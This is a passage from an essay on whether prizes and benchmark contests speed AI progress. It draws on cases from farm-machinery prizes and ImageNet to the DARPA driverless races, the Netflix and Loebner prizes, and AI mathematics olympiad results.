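Supporters of prizes often argue that entrants spend far more than the sponsor pays out. Their usual example is the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for its $10 million purse. Kudymowa and colleagues collected estimates of this kind of spending that ranged from 2 to 50 times the purse. Their best guess is that a large inducement prize attracts 2 to 10 times its value in private money.

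Kudymowa and colleagues did not check the underlying figures, and some are unreliable. One of their sources puts spending on the Ansari X Prize at 40 times the purse rather than 10. They also cite the Royal Agricultural Society's prizes as a case where developing a machine cost three times the reward. But Brunt and colleagues had compared the reward with the sale price of a single machine, which is a poor guide to the cost of developing it. Kudymowa and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to study prizes that attracted little interest.

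Even an accurate ratio of entrants' spending to the purse would not measure how much of that spending the prize caused. If teams spend $100 million competing for $10 million, but would have spent $70 million on similar work anyway, the prize has added only $30 million, or three times the purse. The purse is also only part of the sponsor's costs. Jim English, who has written a book on prizes, estimates that a $50,000 award can cost $500,000 or more, including publicity and administration. If entrants spend 10 times the purse on such a prize, they have at most matched what the sponsor spent.

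Prizes may bring some new money into a field. Thomas Kalil, quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues, suggests that companies may back a team with money they now spend on sponsoring sport, and that wealthy people will pay to be part of a historic event. He adds that most areas of science and technology are unlikely to attract this kind of interest. AI is probably an exception, as the audience for Watson suggests, but companies could have put much of the money they spend on an AI contest into AI anyway.

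### What carries over to AI

After reviewing this literature, Kudymowa and colleagues had medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation. They found only one study, the one on farm machinery, that tried to establish the causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, and they doubted that they could learn much from it about modern prizes. They found the evidence on recognition prizes more convincing, mainly because of the work by Jin and colleagues. Like most economists, they recommended inducement prizes only in particular circumstances. They advised sponsors to invest in prestige and visibility rather than very large cash rewards.

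A more recent review, Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), is more enthusiastic about prizes. Challenge Works has run over 100 prizes in the past decade, so it has an interest in a favorable conclusion, but the review too acknowledges that few studies include a convincing comparison. It states that, on the historical evidence, prizes create new activity without reducing innovation elsewhere. Brunt and colleagues claimed less in their published article, where they attributed part of the increase to redirected effort.

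The findings on prestige and publicity are the most encouraging for AI. A demonstration can provide both, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that people may move into a field for years afterwards. But the study measured papers, citations and careers, not progress in capabilities.

These studies also did not test whether the winning methods worked on other tasks. The Royal Agricultural Society wanted better ploughs, so a rise in plough patents was a success by its standards. But a prize for general AI could produce all the effects these studies found while drawing researchers into narrow work.

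Entrants' patents peaked in the year of the farm show, about a year after the Society announced its prizes, which is consistent with small improvements to familiar machines. If general AI mainly needs engineering, as Goertzel believed in 2011, prizes might speed it up in a similar way, but they are less promising if it needs new scientific ideas. Williams reports wide agreement that prizes are a poor way to support basic research, because a sponsor cannot specify a discovery in advance.

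Sponsors can avoid paying for a result that satisfies the rules but not their purpose. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, but made most of the money depend on sales. Whirlpool met the technical requirements and won the competition in 1993. Its refrigerator then sold less well than expected, and Williams reports that the company never received the prize. An AI sponsor could similarly withhold most of the money until other researchers had used the winning method successfully on different tasks.

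## Studies of how benchmarks steer AI research

AI researchers hold most of their contests among themselves. One group publishes a benchmark, other groups try to beat the best score on it, and the usual reward is a published paper. These contests have run for about forty years and left detailed records, so they provide more direct evidence about AI than farm shows and exhibitions do.

### How the common task method works

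Most benchmarks follow a routine called the common task method, or common task framework:

1. An organiser picks a task, such as writing down the words in a recording, and collects examples together with the right answers.
2. Every team gets the same part of the examples to train its system on. The organiser keeps the rest back as a test set.
3. Each team runs its system on the test set, and a referee marks all the results by one scoring rule, such as the percentage of correct words.
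4. The organiser publishes the scores in a ranking, or leaderboard, and the teams try again.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as its example. A system trains on 60,000 digits, and its score is the percentage of 10,000 others that it identifies correctly.

The test set has to be separate because a system could memorise the answers to the training examples and still fail on new ones. A common test also stops researchers from choosing both the data and the scoring rule for testing their own methods. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) call this bias the "self-assessment trap" in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*.

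### DARPA's speech contests

Before benchmarks, researchers in language technology relied on demonstrations. Senior academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which didn't require results. Researchers showed their systems working on toy problems, and colleagues judged the systems by how surprising they were.

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding for the field was scarce for most of the next 15 years. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the common task method to DARPA's attempt to return to speech recognition without being fooled. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show immediately what the agency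 was getting for its money. The grant would go to the team whose system transcribed the most words correctly from an unseen recording, and every team would have to share its methods.

Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics from recorded speech to estimate the most likely words. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and computers had been too slow and recordings too scarce to train them well.

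The contest settled an argument about which of two existing methods was better, and researchers then moved towards the winner. Faster computers would probably have favoured statistical methods eventually, but without a common score, supporters of the losing method could have kept defending it for longer.

The practice spread to other language tasks and then to images. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent over $6.5 million on a face-recognition contest between 1993 and 1998.

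### Donoho's case for the method

In 2017 the statistician David Donoho argued that the common task method was central to the success of machine learning. He called the method, combined with a culture that judges models by their predictions, the field's "secret sauce". Stolovitzky and colleagues endorse this claim and credit the steady improvements made under this system with much of today's dictation, machine translation and text recognition.

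The method can speed up research by giving faster feedback. Raji and colleagues report that language researchers went from updating their results about twice a year to being able to test an idea every hour. Shared methods also let each team start from the best previous system, so small gains accumulate. If each year's best system makes 10 per cent fewer errors than the last, an error rate of 50 per cent falls to 17 per cent in ten years without any breakthrough.

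Donoho's argument is plausible, but it relies on historical evidence rather than a controlled comparison. Speech recognition stagnated before the contests and improved after them, but over the same period computers became much faster and digital recordings became more plentiful. Nobody knows how fast the field would have improved from these changes alone.

### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet is the most frequently cited case. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released it in 2009, with 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the leading image benchmarks of the time. They could afford this because they paid online workers very little to label the images. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed every year on a subset of about 1.3 million images. In the main task, a system had five guesses at what an image showed.

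The best system in 2011 missed on about 26 per cent of the photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which missed on 15.3 per cent. The runner-up missed on 26.2 per cent, so the rest of the field had hardly improved in a year.

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a system that learns to detect small visual patterns anywhere in a picture and combines them into larger ones. Little about it was new in principle:

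| Ingredient | Before 2012 | In AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | LeNet (1989), with three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable values | Nearly the same design, with eight layers and 60 million values |
| Training on graphics processors | Andrew Ng and his students had shown that it was much faster | Made the larger network practical |
| Large labelled dataset | ImageNet, available since 2009 | Supplied the training pictures |
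| Contest wins by such networks | A Swiss team had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 | Won a much better-known contest by a wide margin |

The field changed quickly afterwards. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues, and found that publications on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to rise rapidly in 2013. Researchers founded a conference on the subject that year. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the deep learning era.

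Companies competed for the few people with experience. Google hired Hinton in 2013 by buying the small company he had formed with two of his students, and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had built LeNet, to start its own laboratory in 2013.

### What the contest caused and what it revealed

The contest showed that a large neural network, trained on many pictures with graphics processors, beat every other method. Someone would probably have discovered this without the contest, but it is unclear how much longer that would have taken and whether people would have believed the result.

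Part of ImageNet's effect came from its dataset, since no earlier academic collection of pictures was large enough to train such a network to the same standard. Li's team could have released the dataset without organising a contest.

The contest itself helped by convincing sceptics. Neural networks had been out of favour since the late 1990s because they were hard to train and did no better than rival methods. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning that only striking results on a familiar benchmark could overcome. He thinks that without such benchmarks "it may have been many more years" before the field accepted deep learning.

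Wilson was describing experts changing their minds, which is different from a television audience being impressed by Watson. Persuading experts may also be more effective, because a benchmark result can change what a local AI expert tells people like Goertzel's potential donors.

However, the shift seems to have already begun. Google founded its deep-learning laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Neural networks were also improving on other image benchmarks and in language processing. Graphics processors were getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI contests, so more teams could have run the same experiment each year. Some of the hiring after 2012 would therefore probably have happened later anyway. Wilson's "many more years" is possible, but it is one researcher's estimate, and the earlier contest wins suggest a shorter delay.

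Graphics processors, the dataset and the contest result all came within a few years of each other, so any of them could have contributed to the 2013 jump in papers, and publication counts can't separate their effects. Work on other methods stayed roughly level, which suggests that deep learning grew mainly by adding researchers and papers rather than by drawing them away from other methods. Even so, most of the field's growth went to deep learning.

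Since 1994, a biology contest called CASP has tested predictions of proteins' three-dimensional shapes every two years, using shapes that only the organisers know. DeepMind's AlphaFold eventually achieved unprecedented accuracy there. Stolovitzky and colleagues consider the contest pivotal, and it made AlphaFold's success hard to dispute. But CASP had been running for more than two decades by then, so the contest alone was not enough to produce a solution.

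### How narrowly researchers concentrate

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) uses data from the website Papers With Code to examine how 26,691 papers on 133 tasks used 2,063 datasets. For each task, it reports a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality more often applied to incomes, which is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one.

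The median Gini coefficient for 2020 was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if they accounted for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of uses. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015. The increase was smaller in language processing.

Researchers often borrowed these datasets from other tasks:

| Field | Papers using a dataset borrowed from another task (median) | Datasets made for the task itself (median) |
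|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Researchers in most fields kept making datasets for their own tasks but used other people's. Only 7.5 per cent of image-generation papers tested systems on data made for that purpose. Twelve institutions produced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all dataset use, which gives a few universities and companies a lot of influence over what the field tries to improve.

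*DataFinder* (2023), a project to recommend datasets to researchers, found the same concentration in a separate collection of papers. In every field, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used a single dataset of recordings for self-driving cars.

These figures do not show that concentration is harmful. A ranking is only useful if many teams take part, and large datasets are expensive to make. Borrowing can help general methods by encouraging people to try an idea from one task on another. Papers With Code relies on volunteers and covers recent work better than older work, so the rise since 2015 is less certain than the level in 2020.

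In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. They found that long-standing groups that spanned several institutions, often with both academic and company members, were the most likely to set new records. They also stressed that results below the record are an important part of the research activity. A leaderboard hides this work, even though a slightly less accurate system may contain a better idea or need far less computing power.

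Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected data on 1,688 benchmarks in vision and language for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Many were never widely used. Scores on a large share of the benchmarks soon approached the maximum, after which a benchmark can no longer separate good systems from better ones. Progress often came in sudden bursts, as with AlexNet.

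### Scores without insight

Benchmark researchers have long shared Lieberman's complaint that contests reward tricks. Raji and colleagues quote Lorenza Saitta, who objected in 1995 that benchmarks let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements to existing methods. They also quote Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out in 2012 that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

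They criticise benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. DARPA's contests tested a specific job, but researchers came to treat ImageNet as a test of vision and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, as a test of language understanding. The makers of GLUE chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly according to licensing and file formats, and did not base the choice on a theory of language. About 45 per cent of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, but only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

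A high benchmark score can look like progress toward general AI when it is not. In 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI. The benchmark's tasks involved short written passages, and a system could do well on them without being able to do much else.

Benchmarks can also narrow the range of methods researchers use. Raji and colleagues cite the history of computer chess, where researchers in the 1960s concentrated on searching through possible moves and neglected other problems. Koch and Peterson describe a similar pattern in deep learning. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest choice is to slightly improve the current best system. Companies have the same incentive, since adding data and computing power is more predictable than looking for a new idea.

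The choice of score also affects what researchers build. Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson found that tables of final accuracy had largely replaced them. Researchers therefore had less reason to build systems that learn from a few examples, as people can, even though this ability would be valuable in a general AI.

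Recent critics are harsher. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers chase top scores for money and reputation, with little scientific or practical justification. They doubt that even ARC, a benchmark designed to encourage new approaches, does more good than harm. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and identified nine kinds of problem, including badly documented data and deliberate gaming of results. More than half of the studies had appeared since 2023. Because the review set out to collect criticism, the number of studies does not show how common these problems are.

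### Whether higher scores carry over

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends benchmarks despite a statistical problem with how they are used, arguing that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Thousands of researchers have tested their systems on the same public test sets and kept whatever scored best, so by the standards of statistics, some of their gains should have come from luck or from fitting the quirks of those examples.

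In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet systems on new photographs, collected in the same way as the originals. The systems scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and a gain on the old test usually came with an equal or larger gain on the new one. The same year, Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested 16 networks on 12 other image collections. Networks with higher ImageNet scores generally did better on those too.

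This is good evidence that the competition led to real improvements in image recognition, but weaker evidence about general ability, because all of these tests involved labelling pictures. An ImageNet score could not show whether a system would be useful for translation.

A method can carry over to other tasks even if a system built with it cannot. AlexNet could only classify images, but its method of training a large neural network on large amounts of data later worked for speech, translation and conversation. Koch and Peterson regret much of what the field has given up, but concede that this narrow approach has brought it closer to general AI. They attribute this progress to the focus on commercial tasks rather than to researchers' freedom to explore, which is the opposite of what Lieberman would have predicted.

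ImageNet's boost to general methods was partly luck. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests used image features that people had designed by hand, and the contest rewarded those specialised methods as readily as it later rewarded a general one. A neural network, the more general method, won in 2012 because it scored best once there were enough data and computing power. Before then, the same emphasis on scores had helped to keep neural networks out of favour.

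### Why direction is easier to measure than speed

Benchmarks clearly influence what researchers work on, and the papers that use a dataset or method can be counted. Their effect on the pace of research is much less certain because, as with prizes, there is no comparison showing how fast research would have moved without them.

Famous examples are a poor guide to how a new benchmark affects progress. People remember ImageNet because a breakthrough happened on it, but many of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues counted attracted few researchers. A fair estimate would have to include the benchmarks that failed.

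Rising scores are hard to interpret. Suppose the best score on a test goes from 50 to 90 per cent in two years and from 90 to 95 per cent in the next two. The smaller second gain suggests that progress slowed sharply, but it still halved the number of errors, and the examples that systems were still getting wrong may have been the hardest.

Studies of prizes outside AI suggest better methods, such as Brunt and colleagues' use of the rotation of farm prizes and Jin and colleagues' use of matched topics. Nobody appears to have published an equally convincing test of whether benchmarks speed up AI, even in the work from 2025. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, for example, uses AlexNet to date the start of the deep-learning era, but does not show whether that era would have started later without the ImageNet contest.

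Such a test would also be difficult because AI systems often have no comparable scores from before a benchmark existed, whereas economists could count farm patents from before and after a prize. NIST noted that there had been no way to make informed comparisons between face-recognition systems before its contest. To estimate the contest's effect on the speed of progress, researchers would have to run the older systems on the later test, and do the same for a similar task that had no contest.

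## Cash contests in AI: DARPA, Netflix, Loebner and mathematics

Some sponsors have offered cash for particular feats of AI, such as crossing a desert without a driver or passing for a human in conversation. These contests left better records of individual entrants than most benchmarks do, so we can often tell who came from outside the field, what they built and where they went next. None of the contests had a control group, so the best available way to judge whether they produced advances that would not have happened otherwise is to compare what the winners built with what other researchers could already do.

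### DARPA's desert races

In its defence law for 2001, Congress set the US armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Progress was slow. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) described a small number of research groups whose vehicles moved slowly because their software needed so much computation. The researchers were counting on faster computers to fix this.

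DARPA offered a $1 million prize to the team whose vehicle drove itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in the fastest time under 10 hours. The organisers made the task easier by giving each vehicle a list of closely spaced coordinates to follow, so it only had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. They also banned teams from using federal money or government equipment, so entrants had to find private backers.

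DARPA received 106 applications, and 13 vehicles attempted the course on 13 March 2004. The best one travelled 7.4 miles before getting stuck on a bank of earth. Another flipped over at its first right-angled turn, and one stopped on a hill because its software did not apply enough throttle. A vehicle built by high-school students hit a wall in the starting area.

Nobody won the 2004 race, so DARPA doubled the prize and held another in October 2005. According to DARPA (2014), 195 teams entered and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists went further than the best vehicle had in 2004. In a third contest, the Urban Challenge of 2007, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars in a mock city. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won the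 $2 million first prize.

### What the races added

Much of the improvement came from engineering. Route Fifty's *Stanford grabs DARPA Grand Challenge purse* (2005) reported that Stanley ran on off-the-shelf computers and sensors. Its body was an ordinary Volkswagen with electronic controls. After the first race, DARPA's technical experts listed 20 noteworthy technologies. Three were only concepts, one was a commercial software package, and several others were better ways to mount, cushion or aim equipment.

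Stanley's software included a notable advance in machine learning. The car's lasers could identify drivable ground accurately only at short range, which limited its safe speed. The software learned what that ground looked like through a camera, then searched for similar ground further ahead. It kept learning as the road surface changed, without hand-labeled images. This was closer to a general method than a better suspension was, although it combined existing ideas.

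The clearest case of additional work came from David Hall, who owned the loudspeaker manufacturer Velodyne and would probably have gone on making loudspeakers without the 2004 race. He entered a truck that steered by a pair of cameras, and it got stuck on a rock after six miles. He then built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. Five of the six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge carried one, and companies developing driverless cars bought many more.

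The contests also supplied people to the driverless-car industry, which barely existed at the time. When Google started its driverless-car project in 2009, it put Sebastian Thrun, the leader of Stanford's team, in charge. It also recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a self-balancing motorcycle for the 2004 race. Other former entrants founded the companies Cruise and Argo AI.

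Commercial service still took a long time. Google's project became Waymo, which started charging passengers in 2018, at first mostly with a safety driver in the car. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. The armed forces fell far short of Congress's target for 2015.

In 2004 DARPA told Congress that it doubted there would be much progress without the contest unless there was "substantial new investment". DARPA was judging its own event, and its statement leaves open whether the investment would have worked just as well. Work on driverless cars also began before the contest. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a van that steered itself most of the way, and a German team led by Ernst Dickmanns sent a car from Munich to Denmark largely under computer control. Thrun and Urmson were already roboticists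 when they entered.

But those earlier drives had not led to an industry, and in 2009 Google could hire people who had just built working vehicles and competed with them. The races probably brought driverless cars forward by some years. It is hard to credit the prize money alone, because DARPA also gave 11 of the Urban Challenge teams up to $1 million each in advance. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists the contest as an example of government-funded academic research.

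Nobody has measured the effect, and DARPA conceded in 2014 that it was not easy to quantify. Luciano Kay, who studied the races, explains in Route Fifty's *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems* that evaluations of prizes sometimes leave out volunteers, part-time participants and indirect investment. These omissions understate the total effort and make it harder to know what the volunteers and investors would have done instead.

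General AI gained much less, because the people who left for Google and its rivals spent the next decade on one hard problem, driving.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' star ratings of films with 10 per cent less error than its own program. It used the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings and gives extra weight to large mistakes. Netflix's program had an error of 0.9525 stars, so the target was 0.8572.

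More than 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix contest, which gave entrants about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers. University researchers had never had so much data of this kind, and it probably attracted many of them as much as the money did. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) describes access to costly data as a strong motive for entering such contests.

One team beat Netflix's program within a week, and by the end of the first year the best entry had improved on it by 8.43 per cent. The rest of the required improvement took almost two more years. In 2009 a merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 10.06 per cent. A rival team matched its score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

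The most influential method was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers that the program learns from the ratings. Suppose a film scores 0.9 for action and −0.2 for romance, and a customer's taste scores 0.8 for action and 0.5 for romance. The program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. It then adds this to the average rating, so if the average is 3.6 stars, it predicts about 4.2. The program doesn't need labels such as "action" to learn the numbers, and in practice they often have no obvious meaning.

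The winners blended hundreds of models, because different models make different mistakes. If one prediction is 0.5 stars too high and another is 0.3 too low, their average is only 0.1 too high. Blending became a standard way to win later data contests, but it can raise a score without teaching anyone much about the problem, which is a mild form of Lieberman's complaint.

Netflix used only a small part of this work. In 2012 its engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote that the company had adopted two methods from the first year's leading entry, which had earned a $50,000 progress prize. These were matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network. Netflix had also evaluated the later blends, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then many customers were streaming films instead of ordering discs by post, and Netflix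 could learn more from what they watched than from the ratings they gave.

The contest drew in new people, including two of the winners, engineers from Quebec who had never worked on recommendations. It also spread ideas quickly. Hundreds of entrants could be running a method within days of its being posted on a blog, and the leaderboard showed whether it worked. But the main ideas were older. Researchers had applied a form of matrix factorisation to recommendations by 2000, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose group brought the Boltzmann machine to the contest, had worked on such networks since the 1980s. The contest therefore applied existing general methods to film recommendations, and there is little sign that it produced new ones.

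Netflix's prize was cheap for what the company received, but prize money is often a small part of a contest's cost. Richard and colleagues report that a 2020 contest on running electricity grids cost 390,000 euros. Only 30,000 of that paid for prizes, travel and the conference, while the rest went to preparing the data, building the contest and scientific advice. Netflix also had not foreseen that researchers would identify some of the customers in its data, and it cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

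### The Loebner Prize and its critics

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment and disco floors, chose a far more ambitious goal. He promised $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program to pass the Turing test. He also insisted on holding a contest every year, with a smaller prize for the best entry, however poor.

The first Loebner contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The museum counted almost 300 spectators, including 70 from the media. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation contributed $80,000 towards the event, which had a prize of $1,500.

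The organisers knew that none of the six programs could pass a real Turing test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub won by choosing "whimsical conversation" as his topic. His program repeated the judges' remarks with the pronouns changed, as the program ELIZA had done in the 1960s, and its nonsensical replies passed for whimsy. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. Three judges also took a woman for a computer, at least one of them because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

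Shieber (1994), a Harvard computer scientist and one of the event's referees, argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that a prize works only if its purpose is clear and the task lies just beyond current technology. His model was the Kremer Prize of 1959, which offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977.

Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, awarded every year to whoever got highest. Somebody wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent a wing in a year, so every entrant builds bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the prize committee announces that flight has made little progress, although scientists have been studying birds and anatomy, and some of that work will eventually matter. The committee head's announcement was a criticism of the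 contest's director, Robert Epstein, who had concluded from the 1991 entries that AI had advanced little since ELIZA.

The argument is strongest against a prize for the best attempt of the year. A da Vinci prize for actual flight would have paid nothing for springs and would have gone unclaimed for centuries, with little harm done. Loebner offered both kinds of prize, but only the annual one could realistically be won.

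Loebner replied in the same issue of the journal, and a chatbot website reproduces his text as *Why a Loebner Prize*. He argued that a dependable annual prize would give entrants time to pursue long-term goals, and that poor early winners would encourage others to enter. He also defended the springs, arguing that a serious effort to fly with them might have led people to understand stress and strain sooner and to build coaches with better suspension.

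His point about accidental discoveries is fair, but it applies to almost any research. His point about time is weak, because a researcher who needed ten years to build something better would win nothing in the first nine, while somebody with a simple trick could collect the prize each year. Weintraub won again in 1992, when there were only three programs instead of six.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, objected mainly to the publicity. In 1995 he called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to end it. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) recounts that Loebner pointed out he would stop only when somebody won the gold medal. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner announced him as a co-sponsor.

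The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the prize committee, tried to save the contest. He proposed an opening round of theoretically interesting tests, such as working out what pronouns refer to, with only the programs that did well going on to entertain the judges. Loebner rejected the idea, and the committee resigned. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) quotes Dennett as saying that the best laboratories stayed away because winning required "too much Disney and not enough science".

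The article's author suspected that leading researchers were also hostile to the contest because they had promised talking machines within a decade, and every year it showed the public that they had failed. That may explain some of their hostility, but the entries were still poor.

Entrants were often frank about their programs' limits. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, called his programs "glorious hacks". In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997), he judged the entries no more capable than programs from thirty years before. But he also said that he had learned a lot about language by building his, and that the contest had got amateur programmers thinking about AI again. Richard Wallace's ALICE, another winner, chose its replies from a very long list of prepared answers and stored nothing from one remark to the next. Wallace released his software for free, and many hobbyists used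 it to build chatbots.

The work of these hobbyists was probably additional, since few of them would otherwise have been doing AI research, but it did not make AI more general. The contest ended after 2019 with the large prizes unclaimed, and the systems that now converse fluently on almost any subject came from neural networks trained on huge collections of text. The contest also did limited harm, because most of the serious laboratories had refused to take part, so it did not divert their researchers.

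Shieber extended his argument to more respectable contests. Entrants in DARPA's annual tests of text-reading software were turning to increasingly simple tricks, such as spotting keywords. He concluded that a test of intelligence would be either too hard for a prize contest or too easy to pass with such tricks, and recommended that experts reward promising discoveries after they are made. But experts can also mistake a real advance for a trick. A committee of linguists, for example, might not have rewarded the hidden Markov models that won DARPA's first speech contests.

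### Two prizes with broad goals

In 2017 the Czech company GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge, one of the few contests with general AI as their stated goal, and promised $5 million over several years. The first round offered $50,000 for a program that could learn gradually, using skills from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. The second, in 2018, offered $15,000 for written proposals on how to avoid a dangerous race to build general AI. Together the two rounds offered 1.3 per cent of the promised sum, and no widely used method can be traced to them.

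Gradual learning was a sensible topic for GoodAI's contest, because a general AI would need it. But the prize was less than many AI engineers earned in a year, and large companies were working on the same unsolved research problem. Anyone who solved it could have earned far more elsewhere.

The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE had more money and a vaguer aim. The Christian Science Monitor's *$5 million prize for A.I. targets the 'dystopian conversation'* reported that teams had to show how people could work with AI on some of the world's "grand challenges". X Prize founder Peter Diamandis said at the 2016 launch that he was tired of gloomy talk about AI. The organisers planned to choose a winner in 2020.

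In 2021, Zzapp Malaria, an Israeli company that uses AI to find and treat the standing water where mosquitoes breed, won $3 million. Aifred Health, which helps doctors choose treatments for depression, received $1 million. Marinus Analytics, whose software helps investigators find victims of human trafficking, received $500,000.

These are worthwhile uses of AI, and the money may well have helped small companies that had trouble raising it. But the entrants were applying existing methods, and the judges did not ask for new ones. The entrants had no common task, so there was no score to measure whether the contest had improved anything.

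### Mathematics for a purse and for an audience

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. AI developers now compete on similar problems in two very different ways.

In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets founded the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. It set aside $5 million for the first openly shared AI model to reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and further money for progress prizes. In the progress contests, entrants submit a model to the website Kaggle, which runs it on 50 unseen problems with limited computing power. Winners must publish their work.

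A team called Numina won the first round in 2024 with 29 correct answers, and a team from the chip company NVIDIA won the second in 2025 with 34. *Math Test?*, NVIDIA's own account of the win, describes how members in the United States submitted a model each evening, waited five hours for the score, and handed over to colleagues in Europe and Armenia. By 1 December 2025 an entry in the third round had reached 38, according to the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). That score was interim, and each round used new problems, so the three scores are not strictly comparable.

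Much of this progress came from companies that were not competing for the prize. Numina adapted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NVIDIA's team started from an Alibaba model and trained it on solutions generated by a newer DeepSeek model. A better free model released between two rounds will raise scores even if the entrants have learned nothing.

The entrants contributed ways to get good answers from small models in limited time, and both winning teams published large collections of problems and solutions that other developers could train on. AIMO Prize (2026) announced a new contest in June that allows only models from three fully open families and has experts grade complete proofs. Anyone can examine how the developers trained those models, so it should be easier to see how much of a result comes from the entrant.

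The large laboratories compete for attention. The IMO pays them nothing, but it provides hard new problems, a fixed date and an easily understood comparison with gifted young people.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 | Two outside mathematicians |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
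| 2026 | Huawei | 42 (company claim) | IMO graders, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu | 42 (company claim) | IMO graders, according to the company |
| 2026 | Four models tested by an investor | 42 each | AI agents |

The conditions also varied. In 2024 Google's systems took up to three days on some problems, and people first translated the questions into a formal language. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both used general-purpose models that worked in ordinary language. OpenAI announced its own result and, according to GDN Online, did not officially enter.

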